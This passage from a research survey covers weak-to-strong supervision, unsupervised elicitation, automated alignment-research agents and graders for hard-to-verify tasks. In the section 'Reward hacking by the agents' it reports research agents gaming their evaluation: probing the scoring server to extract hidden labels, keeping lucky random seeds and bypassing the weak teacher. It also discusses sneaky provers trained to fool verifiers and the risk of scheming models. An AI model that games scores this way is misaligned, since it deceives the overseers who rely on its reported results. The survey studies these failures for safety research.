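The students also did better when a simple classifier could more easily detect the relevant concept in their internal activity. This fits the elicitation account, but the experiments could hardly have supported any other, because Yao and colleagues kept the pretrained models frozen and trained only a small layer on top. The students therefore couldn't learn new internal features from the labels. In the paper's mathematical model, a student without pretraining can't learn the task even from correct labels, so the early failures may have had little to do with weak supervision.

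Their theory also suggests why progress stops. Their bound on the student's remaining error contains the term

$$\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2},$$

where φ is the largest systematic error that the supervisor introduces into training and μ measures how strongly the task itself pulls the student toward the right solution. Further training can't remove this term. A better supervisor can, which is a reason to combine weak-to-strong training with methods that help the judge.

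Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a case in which the student does learn a new feature. They suppose that pretraining has told it roughly where to look. In their model, each task depends on one direction in a space with *d* dimensions, and the student knows only a smaller region, with *s* dimensions, that contains the direction. The weak supervisor's labels show which direction it is. The number of training steps then grows roughly as

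$$s^{3/2},$$

regardless of *d*. In a simulation with *d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128, most of the suitable parts of the student's network lined up closely with the right direction within 10,000 steps, and its other features survived. Standard fine-tuning hadn't finished after 20 million steps, and by then it had largely overwritten a related feature.

The student learns a new task without losing its old abilities, which suggests a low alignment tax, but the two procedures differed in more than their labels. The weak-to-strong student trained on examples from the right region and used a transformed version of the supervisor's scores, whereas the standard student trained on examples from the whole space. Awano and Suzuki also proved less than the name of the effect suggests. In their theorem, the student's error on the new task can't fall below the supervisor's. The student does better overall because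 it keeps its other abilities, which the specialized supervisor never had. The proof covers two-layer networks, which are far simpler than language models.

Other theories explain how the student can beat its supervisor at the same task, but they need further conditions. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they assume that the student can represent more than the teacher, that its training restrains it more strongly from fitting every label, or that training stops early. The paper also analyzes a case where this can happen without a larger student or early stopping, provided there are neither too few nor too many labels. Researchers have not yet agreed on a single explanation, and nobody can yet use the theory to predict how well a given supervisor will do with a much stronger model.

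### Elicitation without a supervisor

A student model that already knows the task may not need the weak labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had pretrained models label their own training data. They describe their approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor.

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels *D* with a high score

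$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D).$$

*P* is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels reflect a single concept the model understands. *I* counts contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. Finally, the model trains on the labels it produced.

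The results below are for Llama 3 models, with GPT-4o's labels for comparison.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

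The reference labels were correct, except in the third task, where they were individual people's judgments. In that task, the model's own labels worked better than the human ones. People are only about 60% accurate at the last task. Wen and colleagues chose it to test whether the method could bring out an ability beyond that of its human supervisors, and it did. They were suspicious of results this good, so they reran the search on a copy of the data without labels and had one team member reproduce the findings with separate code.

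They then tried the method on a commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Before any fine-tuning, the model labeled 5,000 pairs of answers according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built from Anthropic's own high-quality human labels. On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, did worse on mathematics and coding, and learned faster. However, the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, and people might have judged the assistants differently.

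A company could use this method to save money on labels or to get superhuman judgments for a product. It also has a safety use, because a reward model that doesn't learn from human labels won't learn the mistakes in them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) groups the method with debate and bootstrapping. According to the paper, all three make a model's answers more coherent, as judged by the pretrained model. They improve accuracy when the pretrained model is already a good guide to the process that produced the data. If the pretrained model is wrong about the subject in a consistent way, making the answers more coherent won't necessarily correct the error.

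Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method was bound to fail. They pretended to like poems about the sun and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". The model had to pick the better poem without being told about this preference, and it did no better than chance because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't include the sun.

Any capable model is likely to have the concept of mathematical correctness, so a developer may be able to elicit it without saying much. The preferences of a particular user or company may be more like the preference for sun poems, in that somebody has to tell the model about them and the model may misunderstand. Wen and colleagues therefore still want people to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended. They suggest checking this with scalable oversight methods such as model-written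 critiques.

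## Automated research on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, researchers from Anthropic and its fellows program tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which a computer can score without human judgment. Two of the researchers, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on the 2023 experiments at OpenAI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents closed almost the whole performance gap on their main task, compared with less than a quarter for two people.

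### Nine agents and one score

The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. This is what a reward model does, and it was the task on which weak supervision had done worst in 2023. The team held out two other tasks, judging solutions to math problems and judging programs, to test whether methods would transfer.

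Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods:

- training on all the teacher's labels
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- having the student label its own data
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher.

Their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated workspace, from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, their best score was 0.97.

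The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much each training example counts. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Agents also performed worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. Without one, they would run a small experiment to test an idea before spending hours on it.

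The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions without limit, which Wen and colleagues concede made the test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The method that scores best after many attempts on the same data usually scores lower on new data.

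### A method that corrects the teacher's labels

One of the agents' methods, called EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It estimates how far to trust the teacher on each question and corrects the labels accordingly:

1. The untrained student compares the two answers several times, with different prompts and with the answers in both orders. Its average preference becomes a first estimate of which answer is better.
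2. For each question, the method records how confident the teacher was, how strongly and consistently the student leaned one way, and whether the two agreed.
3. From these features, it estimates how often the teacher is wrong on questions of that kind. It has no correct labels to compare with, so it looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable, given the student's opinions.
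4. It combines the teacher's label with the student's opinion to get a corrected probability.
5. The student trains on the corrected probabilities. Its new predictions then serve to estimate the teacher's error rates again, and the method goes through this cycle twice.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let *p* be the student's probability that answer A is better. Let *t* be the chance that the teacher picks A when A really is better, and *f* the chance that it picks A when B is better. If the teacher picks A, the corrected probability is

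$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose the student assigns A a 30% probability. If the teacher is reliable on such questions, with *t* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1, its vote for A raises the probability to 79%. If the teacher is barely better than a coin toss, with *t* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.5, its vote raises the probability only to 34%, close to the student's original estimate.

The 2023 confidence loss also let the student's predictions override its supervisor's labels, but it gave those predictions the same weight on every question. Several of the agents' other methods also relied on the student's knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to correlate with the truth and gave more weight to labels that agreed with it. It then rewarded the student for choosing the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped. Methods like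 these bring out judgments that the student can already nearly make, so they should work less well where its initial predictions aren't useful.

### Transfer to other tasks and to a commercial model

The transfer tests support this. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to the math and programming tasks, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on programming, which was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on programming. Wen and colleagues explain that it depended heavily on the student's opinions before training, which were much poorer on code.

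They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data recording which answers people found more helpful. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as EM Posterior, which scored well below the best method on the original task. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw those preferences out, because they asked only for a one-letter choice and never let the model reason first.

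A single trial of one method doesn't show that the others would fail, but the study had so far succeeded only on small models and had not yet given Anthropic a better commercial reward model.

### Reward hacking by the agents

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the math task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it had the student use that answer and ignore the teacher. On the programming task, agents grouped the programs by the language model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct programs. They also wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked.

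Agents also exploited the scoring server. An agent could change its prediction for a single test question, see whether the PGR rose or fell, and so learn the correct label. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. One agent trained many copies of a model with different random starting values, kept the copy that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

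None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the team detected the hacked entries and disqualified them, but neither publication explains how. The researchers also kept math and programming out of the main search because those tasks were easier to hack.

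Some of these tricks, such as running a program to see whether it works, would be good engineering for a company that only wanted accurate verdicts on programs. Running the program counted as cheating here because the weak teacher stands in for a person supervising work that no test can check, and a method that bypasses the teacher would be useless for such work. Extracting labels from the scoring server is useless to everyone, since outside the experiment there would be no answer key to extract them from.

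### Whether alignment research could keep the gain

The April study measured progress on tasks that already had correct answers, but it argues that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make it possible to bootstrap on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade. Anthropic suggests that people might use the new methods to train agents to evaluate progress on "fuzzier" tasks, such as deciding which research project to take on and what it should include. Anthropic thinks this matters because alignment research, "unlike capabilities research", often involves fuzzy problems.

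If that is right, alignment research has more to gain. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose fuzzy tasks make up a share *q* of the work in some field, and agents do everything else *s* times as fast as people. The whole field then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)/s}.$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose *s* is 10 and fuzzy tasks make up 60% of alignment research but only 20% of capability research. Alignment research then goes about 1.6 times as fast as before, and capability research about 3.6 times. If a new method let agents do fuzzy tasks ten times as fast too, both kinds of research would go ten times as fast as they originally did. Alignment research would catch up, but capability research would also be nearly three times as fast as it was before the new method.

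A difference in fuzziness can therefore help alignment research more than capability research, but it can't prevent capability research from benefiting too. Anthropic's own example, scoping a research project, is as useful to a team building a stronger model as to one studying honesty. The April study's code and data are also public. Such a method would be limited to alignment research only if whoever has it decided to withhold it or to use it only for that purpose.

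Capability researchers may also need weak-to-strong supervision less. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example that research ideas are hard to judge in isolation, but in capability research a good idea eventually leads to better benchmark scores. Similarly, someone training an AI system to make money could reward it for the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. Each step carries more risk and gives more direct feedback. No such gradual path may exist for alignment, because nobody can wait for a misaligned superhuman system to cause a catastrophe and then correct its training.

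The note calls the distinction between alignment and capabilities "somewhat blurry", and in this context treats it as the difference between getting what you can measure and getting what you want. A method that extended training to things people want but can't measure would blur the distinction further.

### Agents that remove specific failures

In August 2026, some of the same researchers asked agents instead to remove ten kinds of undesirable behavior from small open models (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The behaviors included deception, power seeking, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. A later version of the paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

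For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. A method could train the model for about half an hour on one processor, and could not use answers from a stronger model. On each of three to five safety benchmarks, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

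The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that nearly eliminated deception on two benchmarks but had no effect on the third therefore scored zero.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They closed 85% for deception, while methods proposed by experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' methods also worked on an unseen benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable, because the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their proposals after a test, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

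They also let Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The result covers only those ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

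Agents cheated less successfully this time. They submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and another model checked their code before it ran. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

### What the choice of metric changes

PGR rises whenever the student answers more questions correctly, whatever the questions are about. The three tasks in the April study (judging chat answers, math and programs) have obvious commercial uses, so raising PGR on them also increases what a developer can get out of a model. The August score rises only if a model does less of something its developers don't want. A method is disqualified if it makes the model significantly worse on any of three tests, which cover general knowledge, grade-school math and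 following instructions, but it gets no credit for improving on them.

This does not reward more capable models, although the search might find some by accident. It also limits the alignment tax. That limit affected the human proposals. For three of the seven failures people worked on, none of their ideas both passed the capability tests and scored above zero.

However, the limit is looser than it may sound. A method fails only if its score's margin of error lies entirely below that of the original model's score. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 70%, each margin would be about four points either way, so a loss of nearly eight points could pass. The tests also don't measure any ability outside their three subjects. The original abstract described the methods as "preserving general capability", and in the later version the wording became "largely preserving".

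Selecting methods with a safety metric doesn't remove their commercial value. The ten failures include making claims that a source doesn't support, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and exploiting a crude target instead of doing what the user wanted. Customers complain about all of these. The metric only determines which methods the search keeps, so someone else could take the code that Chen and colleagues have published, replace the safety benchmarks with programming tests, and leave most of the rest unchanged.

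The more serious limitation of the August metric is that it works only where someone has already written a good test. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks exist for them, and contrast them with hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight. The April study also used tasks with known answers, but only as practice for tasks without them. Its metric is harder to separate from capability largely because the study's goal is to make supervision work on any subject, including those for which nobody can write a test.

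### Why fuzzy research may resist these methods

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) agrees with Anthropic that alignment research is fuzzier than capability research, but is much more pessimistic about automating it. All four authors work at the AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the original debate paper.

They imagine a developer that uses each generation of agents to study whether the next is safe. This research produces an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume the current agents aren't sabotaging anything, but worry that honest but mistaken research could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe.

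A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, but it can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can't say exactly what makes a picture contain a bus, yet they reliably recognize one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues emphasize two such tasks. One is deciding what indirect evidence, such as an honesty test or an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model, implies about a system that nobody can safely test in the real situation. The other is combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

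The second problem can make an estimate badly wrong even if every paper is sound on its own terms. Suppose ten studies all find no sign of scheming, and each would miss it half the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss a scheming system is

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that makes them miss it. The chance that all ten miss it then rises about a hundredfold, to slightly more than 10%. These numbers are only illustrative. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions.

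The agents' mistakes may also be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. And they can produce far more research than anyone has time to check.

Other sciences have recovered from mistakes like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an aether, and later experiments and theory corrected that belief. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes if the first clear evidence of an error comes from a dangerous system already in use.

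Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for such work. The first is to train them on similar tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. Checking whether it does requires someone to evaluate the harder task, which is the original problem. Anthropic's proposal has the same difficulty, because nobody can calculate PGR without correct labels. If there were correct labels for "does this experiment show that the model is honest?", nobody would need weak supervision for it. Even if a method had an excellent score on chat answers, researchers would have to trust that it also works on questions like this.

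The second is scalable oversight. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling would divide the judgment into parts, but some parts would still be fuzzy, such as deciding how relevant a particular experiment is to the system in question. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the work is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they leave open whether that holds for alignment research. They also argue that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine the parts when their uncertainties are correlated.

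They would like to see experiments on tasks that only experts can judge, and on finished research projects too recent to be in an agent's training data. In both cases the researchers would know the right answer and could measure how much an oversight method helps.

In the August study, Chen and colleagues come closest to replying to the critique. They cite it and argue that their own work avoids the danger because benchmarks fixed in advance decide whether a method works. In doing so, they concede the critique's point about research that has no such benchmarks. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

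One reader of the institute's note replied that people, like agents, find it difficult to do alignment research without a measurable goal. The same reader found it reassuring that AI has so far improved continuously, with smaller gaps between releases. If each generation differs only slightly from the last, evidence about one is more informative about the next, and an error is more likely to show up while it is still harmless. The note treats this as one of the main points of disagreement.

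A weak-to-strong method that worked on most fuzzy tasks could help capability research more than alignment research, even if alignment research has more of those tasks. A team using the method to choose between ideas for a stronger model would discover its bad choices from the benchmark scores, but if it used the method to decide whether the finished model was safe, it might have nothing to check that decision against before release.

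## Oversight as a reward for tasks that are hard to verify

In most experiments with critiques and debate, researchers measured how often the judge was correct but did not train a model on the verdicts. A developer would use those verdicts to reward a model, which might then learn to do better work or to fool the judge. Researchers have studied this mostly in mathematics, where they can check afterwards which happened.

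### Why mathematics and code came first

A program can score a model's attempts at a math problem with a numerical answer by comparing them with the correct answer, and it can score code by running tests. Developers call training on these scores *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. It lets a model learn from far more attempts than people could read. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues from August 2026, credits it with substantial progress in mathematical reasoning and programming.

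Other work has no such check, for various reasons:

- A proof can reach a true conclusion by faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof written in a formal language, but not whether the formal statement means the same as the original theorem.
- An essay can be good in many different ways, depending on its readers and purpose.
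- A research plan pays off late, if at all, and even a finished result may rest on a weak comparison or on the best of many runs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. The developers of 83% of them had published code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or logs that someone would need to reproduce a run.

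Even an exact check can teach a bad habit. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model has nothing to lose by guessing. If a wrong answer instead costs *c*, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reasoning models guess more on factual questions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. On the questions both models answered, R1 was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%) and its confidence better predicted whether it was right. But its accuracy on the extra questions it answered was modest. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unanswered. A version trained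 for reasoning left only 63, but was no more accurate on the questions both answered. A third version, trained only to imitate examples of reasoning, left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause. Benchmarks that count right answers also reward this guessing.

### A grader in place of an answer key

Where there is no answer key, developers can train a model, the *generator*, to maximize its expected score from a grader:

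$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,G(x, y)\,\big].$$

Here *x* is the task, *y* is an attempt by the generator π with parameters θ, and *G* is the grader's score. In RLHF, the simplest case, the grader imitates ratings that people give without help. Researchers have tried to improve the grader by having it check every step, apply a written list of criteria, or use input from critics or debaters, and by having a second grader check its verdicts.

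A good grader can make a mediocre generator much more capable. Suppose the generator solves a certain problem with probability *p* = 2% and the grader always recognizes a right solution. If the generator makes *N* attempts and the grader picks the best, the chance of success is

$$1 - (1-p)^N,$$

which is about 87% for 100 attempts. However, the same formula applies to the rare error that a grader scores above everything else. If one attempt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of picking such an attempt is about 1% with 10 to choose from and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning changes the generator instead of choosing among its attempts, but it too favors whatever scores highest.

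### Grading each step

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways to train a grader for competition mathematics. In *outcome supervision*, the grader learns from whether each solution's final answer is right, while in *process supervision* it learns from people's judgments of the individual steps. The team collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly showed labelers solutions that the current grader scored highly despite a wrong final answer, because each one exposed a mistake in the grader. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

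The process-supervised grader estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates:

$$G(x, y) = \prod_{i} \Pr[\text{step } i \text{ is correct}].$$

Five steps at 95% each give a score of 0.77. If one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08, even with the other four still at 95%.

The process-supervised grader got 78.2% of 500 test problems right when choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, and its lead over the outcome-supervised grader grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised grader and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Because the two large graders had been trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also trained small graders on identical ones, and process supervision again did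 better.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" concludes that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". The paper describes it as the safer method because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, makes the reasoning easier to follow, and gives a model less opportunity to exploit a crude measure of success.

The experiment supports only the part of this claim about performance. Lightman and colleagues measured whether final answers were right, and didn't test whether the reasoning was more honest or easier to follow. They also never trained the generator on the grader's scores, so it couldn't learn to exploit them. The negative alignment tax leaves out the cost of labeling, since people had to label the steps while a program can check final answers almost for free. They reply that this difference would disappear in fields without an answer key, where judging a solution means finding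 its first mistake anyway. They leave open how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

An earlier study of grade-school mathematics by Uesato and colleagues (2022) had nearly the opposite result. According to Lightman and colleagues, process and outcome supervision led to similar accuracy in that study, but process supervision reduced the number of right answers reached by wrong reasoning. This is better evidence of a safety benefit, because it measures the reasoning that process supervision is supposed to improve, but weaker evidence of a capability gain.

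Graders of this kind have had trouble with harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically fail to generalize beyond the two standard problem sets and do worse than language models asked to critique each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a step grader is still a learned model, so a generator can game it just as it can game a grader of whole answers.

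One remedy is to take the step labels from a proof assistant instead of from people. *LeanPRM* (2026) does this to train a grader for proofs in ordinary language. It also makes sure that the grader can't earn its own reward by approving everything. If a proof contains an error, the grader's reward is

$$R = R_c \times R_i,$$

where *R*_c is the share of correct steps that it accepts and *R*_i the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. A grader that accepts all the correct steps and catches one of two errors earns 0.5. One that accepts every step earns nothing.

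### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and made more mistakes.

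Kirchner and colleagues then turned the training into a game between the model, called the prover, and a much smaller verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should be correct and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should be wrong and still convince the verifier.
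3. A new verifier trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the sneaky ones, and the game repeats.

Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role. The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} +v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

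A helpful prover therefore loses by being convincing and wrong.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were right much more often. But it never became as accurate as the model trained only for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the helpful prover's accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for the other model. This loss of accuracy, called the *legibility tax*, is an ordinary alignment tax, and a company that wanted only right answers would have no reason to accept it.

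Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues measured both legibility and resistance to hacking. They trained new provers solely to fool the finished verifiers. When the verifier's pretraining used a thousandth as much compute as the prover's, some attacks succeeded until the fourth round. When it used a hundredth as much, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Training was unstable when the verifier was too small. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the solutions remained hard to follow.

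The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. In a pilot study with design flaws, people found them harder to spot in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such a prover to train critics, which need examples of well-hidden errors. But the same training that produced the legible model also produced this one, which has practiced deceiving people.

The game needs known correct answers to train both players, so it can't yet supply a reward for tasks without an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues left such tasks for future research. They also distinguish a legible solution from an account of how the model reasoned. A clear solution lets a reader check the answer, but the model may have reached that answer in a different way.

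Kim and Lee take this separation further to avoid the tax. They train a solver only to give correct answers, then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer from the solver look convincing. With small open models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee note that the prover may also have scored low because it couldn't think before writing its proof. They didn't test the translations on people, so they showed that translation preserves accuracy but not that the translations are legible to humans.

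### A grader of proofs that is itself graded

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a learned grader to train a model on full mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from small errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The team then trained the grader, called a verifier, to list the faults in a proof and predict the expert's score.

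This rewarded the verifier for the right score even if it had invented the faults. The team therefore asked experts to rate the verifier's reports and trained a *meta-verifier* on those ratings, to check that the reported faults exist and justify the score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier predicts *s*′, the verifier's reward, provided that it keeps to the required format, becomes

$$R_V = (1 - |s' - s|) \times m,$$

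where *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the report. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

The generator trains on the verifier's scores, and it also has to assess its own proof:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

In this formula, *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the generator gives its own proof, and *m* is the rating of the generator's self-assessment. If the generator writes a worthless proof, it can earn 0.24 by admitting this and accurately describing the faults, but it earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. If only right answers were rewarded, it would earn nothing in either case.

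The whole procedure closely follows recursive reward modeling until the last rounds:

| Stage | Recursive reward modeling | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A user evaluates outcomes | Experts score proofs |
| Grader | A reward model learns from the user's judgments | A verifier learns to find faults and predict scores |
| Generator | A new agent trains on the reward model | A proof writer trains on the verifier's scores |
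| Help with judging | Trained agents help the user evaluate harder work | The verifier lists possible faults for experts to review |
| Later rounds | The user goes on judging, and the tasks become broader | Automatic labels replace the experts, and the tasks remain competition proofs |

Leike and colleagues had suggested asking for explanations because these are usually easier to judge than to produce. Shao and colleagues similarly found that checking a reported fault was easier than finding one, and they used this to automate the labels. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds they used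 only automatic labels, which they say agreed well with expert judgment.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and kept revising the best until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had gone by. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but the verifier graded those proofs. Those scores are weaker evidence, because only DeepSeek's model had been trained to satisfy that verifier.

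Shao and colleagues set out to make AI more capable at mathematics, and succeeded with a method that resembles a safety proposal. The training also made the model more candid about its own work. Before it, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Afterwards, when it failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. This is a form of honesty that mathematicians would value in a product. But nobody tested whether the model would be as candid about anything else, or how well the verifier would work against a generator that was trying to deceive it.

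The final system used a single model for both writing and checking, so the 64 checks are likely to miss the same flaws, just as research agents with the same weights are likely to. If the model can't recognize a certain kind of flaw, running more checks doesn't help.

### Rubrics and debaters as graders

For essays, medical advice or research plans, developers often split a judgment into a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model can check one at a time. If *c*ᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, a simple rubric reward is

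$$G(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(x, y),$$

with a weight *w*ᵢ for each criterion. A rubric for a research plan might ask whether it names a control group, says which result would refute the hypothesis, and fits the budget.

Yang and colleagues describe many ways to write such rubrics. Some developers derive them from an expert's answer, or from what distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. Others use a program to check what it can, such as a word limit, and a model to judge the rest. In several systems from 2026, the criteria change during training. EvoRubrics trains the rubric writer together with the model being graded, and AMARIS revises the rubric using a record of the model's earlier behavior. If a rubric gives several answers the same score, Tournament-GRPO ranks them by repeated comparisons.

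People can read a rubric and object to its standard, but the rubric can still omit what matters most. A generator could satisfy the example above by adding one sentence for each criterion to a plan that isn't worth carrying out. The survey cites a 2026 experiment in which biases in a rubric became strategies that the model learned during reinforcement learning.

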